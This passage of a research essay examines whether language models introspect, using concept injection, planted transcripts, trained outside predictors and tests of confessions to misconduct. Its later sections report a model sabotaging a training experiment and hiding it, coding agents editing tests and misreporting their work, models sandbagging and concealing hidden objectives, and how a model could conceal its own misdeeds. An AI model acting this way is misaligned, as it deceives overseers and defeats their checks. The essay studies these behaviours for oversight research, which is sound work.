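They argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "cake" for bread, but the wrong guesses showed no such relation to the injected concept. This part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because the scoring instructions counted any guess in the same area of meaning as correct, so a near miss would hardly ever be among the wrong guesses. Even with this generous scoring,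 though, Qwen named the right concept far less often than it reported an injection.

Two other results support their argument. In a set of trials with Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began to reply, it still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less at the later layers. This suggests that many of the correct names probably came from the injection pushing Qwen to talk about the concept as it wrote.

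Injections also made Qwen more likely to agree with plainly false statements. At one setting, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain those reports.

An earlier version of the paper went further and argued that Qwen had direct access to the disturbance rather than inferring it. The researchers showed an injected Qwen a transcript of a conversation with another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no information about the other model's activations, so a "yes" could only be a side effect of its own injection. With concepts injected in early layers, Qwen answered yes much more often about itself than about the other model.

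However, the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it said yes about as rarely as it had about the other model. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, Qwen's rate of saying yes rose sharply, though it often stayed below the rate for questions about itself. They take the remaining gap as some support for direct access, but the results changed so much with the wording that they lost confidence in the claim. They still conclude that the models can introspect, in the limited sense of noticing an anomaly.

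### A signal that the answers understate

A model may also detect something that its final answer doesn't reveal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B into word probabilities, as though the model had to answer from that layer. After an injection into the earlier text, the probability of "yes" began to rise at around layer 48 of 64 and came close to 100% at around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models, even in trials where the models denied that anything had happened.

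Counting a model's answers can therefore miss most of the signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to deny having inner states, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also replaced the concept patterns with random noise of the same size. On average, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. A detector that responds whenever activations are too large should have reacted to both. A more selective detector might ignore noise, but Qwen's activations also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. Qwen could identify the injected concept by its number in a freshly shuffled list, so a simple bias toward saying the concept's name can't account for that result.

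Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist. They add that a model may carry such information without recognising it as a sign of interference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that Qwen can report injections using information unavailable to outsiders. They state that none of their results requires second-order monitoring.

Some of their other results favour the sceptics. Qwen did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained it, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of interference had occurred. It was 68% to 84% accurate when asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, a question it might answer without considering interference. The document that helped Qwen so much had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which then reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had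 none.

Lindsey claims only a "functional" introspective awareness that is highly unreliable and depends on context. Singh and colleagues say that they don't attribute a stronger notion to the researchers they criticise, and that they are concerned about what a term like "introspective awareness" suggests. To that extent, the two sides are using the same term for different things.

But they also disagree about the evidence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists Lindsey's four criteria: the report must be right (accuracy), depend on the state it describes (grounding), do so by an internal route (internality), and involve some representation of the state as the model's own (metacognitive representation). The last is very close to Singh and colleagues' second condition.

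The same paper rejects the choice between introspection and anomaly detection. It argues that detecting a change in one's own processing is introspective access, as long as the report is grounded and internal and the change isn't translated directly into an answer. That last requirement excludes the threshold rule, so the paper and its opponents nearly agree on this point. In the paper's experiment, the researchers ask a model which of ten positions they altered, if any, and a general push towards "yes" can't pick out the right one.

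*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found evidence against the simplest threshold rule, since a single linear factor could not explain how models detect injections. It traced detection in Gemma-3-27B to a circuit that answers "no" by default, unless earlier layers pick up signs of an injection and switch that default off. This is more complex than comparing one number with a threshold, but it could still be an alarm, because the circuit as described doesn't require the model to represent its states as its own.

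### What an oddity detector predicts for "bread"

Whether a general oddity detector can explain the experiment in which Lindsey planted the word "bread" depends on what the detector compares.

A detector that reacts to any irregularity could explain why Claude normally disowns a planted word. But injecting a concept adds a second irregularity, so such a detector should make Claude disown the word at least as often, whichever concept is injected. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude disowned the word less often when the injected concept matched it, which is strong evidence against a detector that ignores content. Because Claude's verdict depended on which concept was injected, Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion about injections can't simply be extended to planted words.

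A narrower detector would react only when a word conflicted with the model's predictions. Only injecting a matching concept would make the model predict "bread", so the control with random concepts is no evidence against such a detector.

Such a detector would meet Singh and colleagues' first condition but not necessarily the second, because a model can compare a word with an expectation without representing that expectation as its own intention.

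Lederman and Mahowald also planted an odd word, though for a different purpose. They took Lindsey's test for injections, in which the assistant's first reply is "Ok," and replaced that reply with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." When they injected nothing, neither model ever reported an injected thought, so an out-of-place word in the model's own turn was not enough to make it report interference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a general sense of something unusual leads a model to accept whatever explanation the question offers. But Singh and colleagues did get false reports with their obsessive prompts, so perhaps a single word was too little, or the models differ.

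Their prompt-only condition can't be used unchanged for planted words. A model asked whether someone injected a thought is wrong if it mistakes a prompt for an injection. But suppose a user told Claude to think constantly about bread, and Claude then said it had meant the planted "bread". Claude may be right even if the inclination came from the prompt, just as a person who orders a pizza because of an advertisement still means to order it.

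Singh and colleagues also describe three signs that would be better evidence of second-order computation and are easier to apply. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should work for different kinds of abnormality. The model should also use it for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. Finally, researchers should be able to separate it from the cue that triggers it.

The evidence from planted text on the first two is weak. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 was much worse at spotting planted earlier replies than planted openings, and across models, detection was almost unrelated to resistance. The cache swaps are more relevant to the third. They showed that the deciding cue was not how unlikely the answer originally was for Llama, but it could still be how well the answer suited the question.

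### Mistaking someone else's words for one's own

Philosophers have another reason for doubting that models introspect, based on the mistakes that introspection seems to rule out. A person can mistake boredom for hunger, but someone who feels hungry doesn't have to work out whose hunger it is. Sydney Shoemaker called this immunity to error through misidentification.

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models lack this immunity because their self-reports rest on public text, which would support the same judgement about any other system. Zakharova's example is an experiment in which Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to estimate its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model judged this from text it had just written, and it could have judged another model's text in the same way. This leaves open a question that doesn't arise with hunger: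 "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?"

With planted text, this possibility becomes an actual mistake. Gemini correctly reported that a bug had been fixed, but it claimed to remember doing the work when Claude had fixed it.

One reply is that people don't have this immunity for their past writing either. Anyone might find a classmate's old school essay and mistake it for their own. If introspection brings immunity, it does so for states that a person is aware of from the inside, and the authorship of a text isn't one of them. Gemini's mistake shows that it judged authorship by reading, but not that it has no other access to its states.

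Not every mistake about planted text bears on the argument. Zakharova cites Salje's discussion of thought insertion, in which people experience their own thoughts as someone else's. These people fail to claim something that is theirs, but immunity only excludes claiming something that belongs to someone else. By that standard, a model makes the relevant error when it claims a planted turn, but not when it disowns its own work.

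The argument also depends on the evidence being public, and in some experiments it isn't. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, Qwen could only have used its own activations. Zakharova, following Gareth Evans and others, holds that immunity comes from information that leaves no doubt about whom it concerns. Activations seem more likely than text to provide such information, since a model can access only its own.

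A defender of introspection could also use Evans to explain why Claude wrongly claimed "bread" after an injection. Evans held that seeming to remember an event from another person's past would not be real memory, so the mistake would not count against memory in general. Similarly, Lindsey tampered with the states that Claude may normally rely on, so an error under those conditions is weak evidence about Claude's ordinary reports.

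But a private source of information gives this security only if the model treats the information as being about itself. Lederman and Mahowald disturbed Qwen's own activations and gave it no information about the other model's. At many of the layers where they injected concepts, Qwen was about as likely to say that someone had tampered with the other model as to say that someone had tampered with Qwen itself. It was attributing its own disturbance to another model, which is not the error that immunity rules out. Still, the result suggests that Qwen could not tell from whatever it detected whose activations the researchers had changed.

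## Does a model explain itself better than an outsider who has the same transcript?

If a model can access its own states, it should sometimes have information about its behaviour that an outsider with the same transcript lacks, whether or not it represents those states as its own. A recognition gap can't show that it has this information, because an outsider could often have used the same clues. Testing for it requires giving an outsider the same transcript and questions, then comparing the outsider's answers with the model's.

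An untrained outsider would be too easy to beat. Another model may know little about Claude's habits, and would then lose only because it lacked information that anyone could get by observing Claude. Researchers therefore train the outsider first.

### Training two models on the same facts

*Looking Inward* introduced what has become the standard test. The researchers recorded a target model's answers to many questions, then trained both the target and a different model on those records to predict some property of the target's answers, such as the second character. Both models have the same evidence, so if the target predicts its own answers to new questions better than the other model does, it may be using something that the records don't contain.

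Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. When both models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. If either model were simply the better predictor, it would have won both tests.

The advantage did not appear on a test of sycophancy, where the self-trained model scored 74.5% and the cross-trained one scored 76.5%. The method also failed when the answers were long.

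Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made the same comparison for questions about what happens inside a model. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the trained models had to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, Qwen completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome, and the trained models had to predict the effect on its answer. The table shows how often the trained models got the whole prediction right.

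| Predicting Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | Replaced activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The bottom row is relevant to experiments with planted text because experimenters usually question models without this training. If Qwen had useful information about itself, it hardly used that information until the researchers trained it to.

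### Explanations that help someone else predict

An explanation can also prove its worth by helping another reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

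normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30%, because it would have removed nine of every 30 errors. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Any sensible explanation might help, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

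| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, by margins too consistent to be luck. Some models could have drawn on reasoning they wrote before answering, but the Gemma models don't reason this way and still had an advantage. Other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% as much benefit. If predictors were right 70% of the time without help, a 3-point advantage on this measure would mean less than one percentage point of extra accuracy.

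Even that small advantage may not come from introspection. Each outsider had explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, rather than trying to explain the target. An outsider that had studied the target's other judgements might have done as well as the target. Also, a model that considers chest pain during exercise the best sign of heart disease will probably mention it when asked to explain a judgement and rely on it for the next patient. It can describe that opinion without observing how it reached either judgement.

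Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

### Where outsiders do as well

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without training them for the task. They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical. A model's probabilities reveal which sentence it favours:

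preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, then checked whether its stated preferences matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched other models'. A model usually resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so they controlled for how similar each pair of models was. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

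The models' answers did not match their own probabilities better than a twin's, as they should have if the models could consult those probabilities. The correlation between what a model said and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and once the researchers allowed for similarity, they found no sign of an advantage for the model itself. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, had the same result. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they evidently understood them.

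The experiments on temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also gave negative results. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan had Gemini judge its temperature from a sentence it had written, because it usually denied having such a setting when asked directly. Song and colleagues repeated this with four newer models and varied the instructions. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when told to write a factual one, whatever the actual setting. When the models judged both their own sentences and one another's, their accuracy was no better than chance, and it was no higher for their own sentences.

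This was a hard test to pass because the software applies the temperature only after the model has computed its probabilities, so the setting is never in the activations. The only private evidence a model could have is that it gave low probabilities to the words the software picked.

The negative result closest to ordinary self-explanation comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and changed the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

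The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions, asking the model right after its own reply whether the edit would have changed what it did. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about themselves and as many about each other. When tested on about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target, the self-trained model did not beat the cross-trained one for either target. The test could have missed a lead of two or three points, but not one as large as the 25 points Li and colleagues found with the same pair of models.

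Claude Opus 4.8 also did about as well as the trained models just by reading the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues then gave Opus three tools for reading the target's activations, and none of them helped. With Gemma as the target, Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Either the tools failed to extract useful information from the activations, or the activations held little about the causes of these behaviours that Opus couldn't infer from the text.

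### Why the results conflict

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model may first need to learn how the target generally behaves, which takes far more data for varied conversations than for multiple-choice questions with hints.

The length of the answers may matter too. Qwen can predict the answer it would give without a hint just by answering a multiple-choice question, which it can do in one step. It would have to work out much of a long reply before it could answer yes or no about whether an edit would change that reply. *Looking Inward*'s method failed on long answers, which fits this explanation.

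Similarity between models also accounts for part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues point out that *Looking Inward* gave both models the same training data but did not otherwise control for similarity. Li and colleagues' remaining task shows how much similarity can matter. They took patterns from Llama-3.1-8B's activations and trained several models to describe the kind of text that produces each one. A language model scored the descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with reference descriptions. For ordinary activations, the score, also out of 100, reflects how well the description predicted where the pattern would appear.

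| Model trained to describe Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its input aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target model, did as well as the target itself. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's success depends on how similar its activations are to the target's. In this task, the researchers fed the target's activations to every model, including the outsiders. Llama did better than Qwen because it could read them more easily. This is useful for building such tools, but it isn't evidence that a model has information about itself that no outsider can get.

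In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that models trained to explain the predictions of similar models often ended up describing their own current behaviour more faithfully than the behaviour in their training examples. A close relative trained to explain a model may therefore be a somewhat less accurate outsider, because it is partly describing itself.

Outsiders can also do well because they often get the same questions right and wrong as the target model, which hides any private information the target has. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used another model's activations generally did about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so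 evidence of whether an outsider would answer correctly was also good evidence of whether the target would.

When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the target's activations gave an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on maths. That makes sense if models differ in which facts they have memorised. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because, on these questions, anything in the outsider's activations about its own success points to the wrong prediction about the target's. The classifiers also show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model can report it.

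The surest way to keep an outsider from matching the model is to ask about something the text doesn't reveal. Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence over 50 turns and, after each turn, gave them a score calculated from their activations. The models had to raise the score without knowing what it measured. Any influence they had on it was small and varied between models and datasets. This tests control of internal states, which may be harder than reporting them, but it suggests that models succeed less often when the text doesn't contain the answer.

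### Running the same computation again

Even if a self-trained model beats every outsider, it may not have observed anything about itself. *Looking Inward* proposes that the models simulate their own behaviour. For example, a model asked for the second character of its answer would work out the answer internally and then pick out the character.

A commenter on the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* objected that this is closer to rephrasing the question than to introspection. The commenter compared it to fitting both a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models might well agree with each other more than with the logistic ones, but that would not make linear regression introspective.

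The objection is strong when a model is asked what it would do. Silently answering the original question would not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, because a third party who can use the model could ask it that question and read the answer.

Simulation is also a poor substitute for remembering why something happened. Rerunning the greyhound question may be enough for a model to disown "Tuesday". But if something earlier had pushed it towards "Tuesday" without showing in the text, rerunning the question from the text alone would not reveal that cause.

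### Combining the two methods

Planted-text experiments usually compare a model with itself under different conditions. Wang and colleagues' test with replaced turns came closest to using outside readers, but every model in that test was an outsider. Their tests on records of longer tasks, where models had to identify their own work, have most of what a proper comparison needs. A proper comparison would also show GPT-5.2 samples of Opus's work and then ask it which records Opus had written.

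A fuller experiment would train the outsider as well. A researcher could take two open models, such as Llama and Qwen, and have Llama answer several thousand everyday questions. In half of the conversations, the researcher would replace Llama's reply with one it had written on request in another conversation, in its ordinary style. Some of these replacements would argue for Llama's usual choice and others against it, so that neither style nor opinion revealed which replies had been replaced. Both models would then train on the same labelled examples to say whether Llama had written the reply in that conversation. The researcher would test them on new questions, then repeat the experiment with their roles swapped.

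Training could change Llama's behaviour, so that it no longer behaved like the model that wrote the replies. To prevent this kind of change, Karvonen and colleagues tried a training penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty did not improve the model's predictions about itself, but it would keep the labels valid.

If Llama beat Qwen, the researcher could add a close relative of Llama to see whether a similar model would do as well as Llama itself. The researcher could also test a copy of Qwen that had additionally seen a hundred of Llama's answers to each test question. If that copy did as well as Llama, an outsider could gain Llama's advantage by observing enough of its answers.

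A final round would remove any useful clue from the text. The researcher would inject a concept while Llama processed the question, as Lindsey did with Claude, and stop injecting it before the planted reply. By sampling Llama's free answers in the same altered state, the researcher could measure how likely it had been to give that reply. The researcher could then pair conversations with identical text, where Llama had been likely to give the reply in one but not in the other. Qwen would have to judge both the same way, and so would Llama if it reran the question from the words alone. If Llama still told them apart, it would be using its earlier state.

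## How far can planted transcripts test a confession to real misbehaviour?

Most of the experiments so far concerned harmless choices or text the model would never have written. Developers also question models about actual misconduct. In a test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training experiment by replacing vectors the experiment depended on with zeros, and let the run appear successful. The model disclosed the change only after it was questioned directly.

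### Admitting the act, the wrong and the knowledge

A model in this position might admit that it put in the zeros, that doing so was wrong, or that it knew this at the time. The record shows the zeros. Judging them wrong also requires some idea of what the researchers wanted. But the model knew at the time only if its reasoning or activations marked the act as wrong before it acted.

A model may say "I knew it was wrong" because it judges the act wrong now and assumes it would have judged it the same way then, without consulting its earlier state. An outside reader could make the same assumption about the model.

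Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows what it knew. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. For example, one specification required a palindrome checker to ignore punctuation, but a test passed only if the checker rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or editing the test file, which the instructions forbade. Two Claude models never cheated, but the other five cheated in 467 episodes. Two judge models compared the agents' reasoning with their final reports. The table shows three of the five models that cheated.

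| Model | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Reasoning called it a hack or cheating | Report explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 57% | 84% |
| All five that cheated | 97% | 34% | 30% |

In 34% of the episodes, the agent had recognised the conflict but its report left it out or misrepresented the code.

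How many of these agents knew they were doing wrong depends on what counts as knowing. Nearly all of them recognised the conflict, but only about a third called their approach a hack or cheating. The instructions also set competing requirements, since the agent had to follow the specification but the task would be accepted only when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 further episodes. Some agents may therefore have known about the conflict without regarding their solution as forbidden.

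Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) apply a similar standard to lies in *Did you lie?* A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They trained 13 models to hide something and checked in the models' reasoning that they knew what they were denying. This check works only for knowledge that a model reveals somewhere. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities instead had a median balanced accuracy of 50% to 65% on these models, where 50% is chance. If a model's reasoning is missing or uninformative, investigators may have little evidence besides its confession.

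### Planting the same act

To find out what such a confession is worth, an experimenter could compare genuine misconduct with planted misconduct:

1. Run the model many times on tasks that tempt it to cheat, and keep the conversations in which it does.
2. Take conversations in which the same model did the same tasks honestly. Replace the honest act with the matching act from a cheating conversation, and correct any later tool results that no longer fit.
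3. Remove the model's reasoning from both sets, because a line such as "this is a hack" would let it read what it had known.
4. Send both sets through the same software and ask the identical question, such as "Did you know at the time that this was wrong?"
5. Count how often the model says that it knew in each set.

The planted acts have to go into honest conversations, because pasting an act back into the conversation it came from would leave the model's activations unchanged, with nothing to compare. But the cheating conversations may already look suspicious before the act, so an outside reader should also judge both sets of conversations.

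The experimenter should ask about the act, its wrongness and the model's knowledge in separate copies of the conversation. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) got more admissions from a model when they began with a multiple-choice question, because the model tended to stick to its earlier answer.

Adding honest conversations, with nothing planted, would show how readily the model confesses when it has done nothing wrong. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden traits it had not been trained to have, such as subtly promoting itself. It falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the trait, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Llama also said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective", so even a small change of wording could make the comparison unreliable.

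Both rates also have to come from the same trained version of the model, because a confession rate from one release is a poor guide to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but when they failed, one version admitted it 26% of the time and another 90%. In another test, the researchers continued training ten copies of the same half-trained model, which then admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

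### What the two rates allow

Let *f* be the share of planted acts after which the model says it knew, and *r* the corresponding share of genuine acts. The experimenter wants to find *k*, the share of genuine acts that the model committed knowingly. Let *c* be the share of those knowing acts that it confesses to.

The calculation needs one assumption, that the model confesses equally often to planted acts and to genuine acts it committed unknowingly. The genuine confessions then come from two sources:

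r = k × c + (1 − k) × f

Since *c* can't be more than 1, *r* can't be more than k + (1 − k) × f. Rearranging gives a minimum for the share of knowing acts:

k ≥ (r − f) ÷ (1 − f)

A confession to a single act multiplies the odds that the model knew by *c* ÷ *f*, which is at most 1 ÷ *f*. Suppose the model confesses to 70% of its genuine acts.

| Share of planted acts the model confesses to | A confession multiplies the odds by at most | Even odds become a probability of at most | Share of genuine acts committed knowingly |
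|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 | 62.5% | At least 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% | At least 67% |

If a model says "I knew it was wrong" after 70% of its real misdeeds and after 60% of planted ones it never committed, each confession is weak evidence that it knew. It may have knowingly done wrong in as few as 25% of the real cases, with the rest being innocent mistakes. Even that minimum is uncertain in a small experiment. With 100 conversations of each kind, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true minimum could be zero.

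The even odds in the table are only a convenient starting point. When the planted rate is 10%, at least two thirds of the genuine acts were done knowingly, so someone judging one of them should start from odds of at least 2 to 1 that it was.

The model may also confess to planted acts more often than to its own. The minimum above is then negative and useless, but the same equation gives another minimum. Since *c* can't be less than 0, *k* must be at least 1 − r ÷ f. If a model confessed to 60% of planted acts and only 30% of its own, at least half of its own acts would have been knowing, and it would have concealed many of them. Wang and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could produce this pattern if it could tell planted misconduct from its own. It could flag the planted acts and keep quiet about its own.

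### When planted acts are a poor substitute

The assumption fails if the model recognises planted acts and disowns them. Suppose it would say "I knew" after 60% of the genuine acts it committed unknowingly, and after the same share of planted acts that it took for its own. If it disowns 88% of planted acts, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with planted records of misconduct, it can confess only to some of the remaining 12%. It would then say "I knew" after just 7.2% of planted acts (60% of 12%).

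With a genuine rate of 70%, the experimenter would conclude that at least 68% of the real acts were knowing, when the correct minimum is 25%. A single confession would appear to raise a 50% probability to as much as 93%, when the correct limit is 62.5%. The confessions would look much more informative than they were only because the model was good at spotting planted text.

One remedy is to ask the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, whether it wrote the act, and then recalculate the planted rate using only the acts it says it wrote. In this example, that would bring the rate back to 60%. But those may be the mildest or most ordinary acts, so the experimenter should report both rates. Taking acts from the model's own cheating conversations, as in step 2, also avoids planting text in a foreign style, though the act may still clash with what the model was about to do.

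The scoring also has to distinguish confessing to misconduct from condemning it. When Wang and colleagues planted records of misconduct, Opus 4.5 acknowledged in about 48% of cases, without prompting, that the earlier actions were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 17%, while most models were below 10%. The researchers call these replies confessions, but their definition included merely alerting the user to earlier suspicious actions. If Opus's 48% acknowledgement rate and 88% denial rate come from the same runs, it both condemned the conduct and denied being its author in at least 36% of them.

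Planted acts can also make confessions look less informative than they are. When a model misbehaves unknowingly, the misbehaviour is probably hard to spot, so the model may also miss it on rereading. It will say "I knew it was wrong" more often about a blatant planted act. Models can also judge an action less harshly when it is really their own, which would lower the confession rate for genuine acts.

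An experiment on factual errors shows how misleading this could be. Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained two versions of GPT-4.1 to report their mistakes, then showed them wrong answers and asked whether these were correct. Both versions rejected 89% of the wrong answers that the model never gives. Of the wrong answers it does give, one version rejected 47% and the other 27%.

With a planted rate of 89%, the equation would imply that the two versions knew about and concealed at least 47% and 70% of their own errors. It is much more likely that they believed many of those answers. The question was about whether the answers were correct, not what the versions had known earlier, but a model could misjudge its own conduct in the same way.

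The best solution would be to measure false confessions about real acts that the model committed unknowingly, rather than planted ones. Ozer and Nti's agents provide almost no such cases. In all but 13 of the 467 episodes, the judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict. Twelve of those 13 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which returns only a summary of its reasoning and may have recognised more conflicts than the summary shows. Tasks with conflicts that are easier to overlook would produce more honest mistakes.

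### Models trained to confess

Lee and colleagues, whose work Nguyen and colleagues cite, trained agents to report their own misbehaviour so that people could oversee them. In such work, a false confession usually means admitting something that never happened. A model that never does this could still wrongly say "I knew" about something that did happen.

In OpenAI's method, the model writes a separate report after its answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a judge model rewards this report only for honesty, and that a confession doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. They expect the model to learn honesty because pointing to a real fault is easier than inventing a convincing denial.

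In one experiment, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It got some of the counts wrong but added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which fooled a weak judge. During training on such tasks, the judge became worse at catching these failures in the answers, while the confessions became nearly 100% accurate, even though the same weak judge scored them. The confession is honest and useful, but anyone could have written it by counting the words.

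Barak and colleagues also looked at conversations in which no bad behaviour had occurred. Most of the reports correctly denied the behaviour or didn't mention it, both before and after training. When bad behaviour had occurred, training generally made the reports more explicit about it. One exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers without explicitly saying that it had done so to stay below the limit, a motive that a reader could not have confirmed from the answers alone.

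They point out that a confessing model can consult the activations from its original work, including any reasoning it never wrote down. They wanted to know whether this makes confessions more accurate on a model's own transcripts than on another model's, but had not yet tested it.

Li and colleagues came close to that comparison. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them. They then gave it tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher price, and told it to keep the objective secret. When they asked directly whether it had a hidden objective, the model almost always admitted it, whereas GPT-4.1 without this training never did. The trained model falsely admitted a hidden objective in at most 1% of answers when it had none.

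The hidden objective was in the model's instructions, so the model could confess by reading them. Its admissions depended on what the instructions contained, whether or not it had achieved the objective. Li and colleagues also questioned the trained model about transcripts that the untrained GPT-4.1 had produced. The trained model detected hidden objectives in these transcripts only slightly less well, though it revealed fewer details about them. It had done none of the work in them, so the misdeeds were in effect planted, yet it still confessed to them. The model is therefore useful for auditing what a transcript contains, but its confession is weak evidence about its own earlier state.

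The training exchanges also blurred the difference between being wrong and lying. Some included the question "Were you telling the truth in your previous response?" and taught the model to reply "No, I was not telling the truth" after any wrong answer. In a later check, Li and colleagues planted a right and a wrong answer to each of 400 new questions. The model reported correctly on 96% of these answers, so it admitted at least 92% of the wrong ones. If an investigator thought a wrong answer was equally likely to be a lie or an honest mistake, such an admission could raise the probability of a lie from 50% to at most 52%.

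Admitting planted errors may be too easy to teach a model much. Chaurasia and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 readily admitted planted wrong answers without being trained to, when nothing in its instructions discouraged it. When Li and colleagues trained a model on the admissions but not on the wrong answers, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. Telling the model to answer falsely during training restored some of the effect of training on both.

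Using the model's natural mistakes did not solve the problem. Chaurasia and colleagues compared training on those mistakes with training on wrong answers that the original model never gave. In both cases, the model learned to give the wrong answers as well as to admit they were wrong. The version trained on natural mistakes was much less likely to disclose hidden objectives, but it gave wrong answers to 11% of the factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 48% for the other version. The researchers found that how strongly the model believed its natural mistakes had little effect.

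Running the matched test before and after confession training would help show what the training changed. If the model became more likely to say "I knew" after both genuine and planted acts, it would have become more willing to confess, but each confession could be weaker evidence than before.
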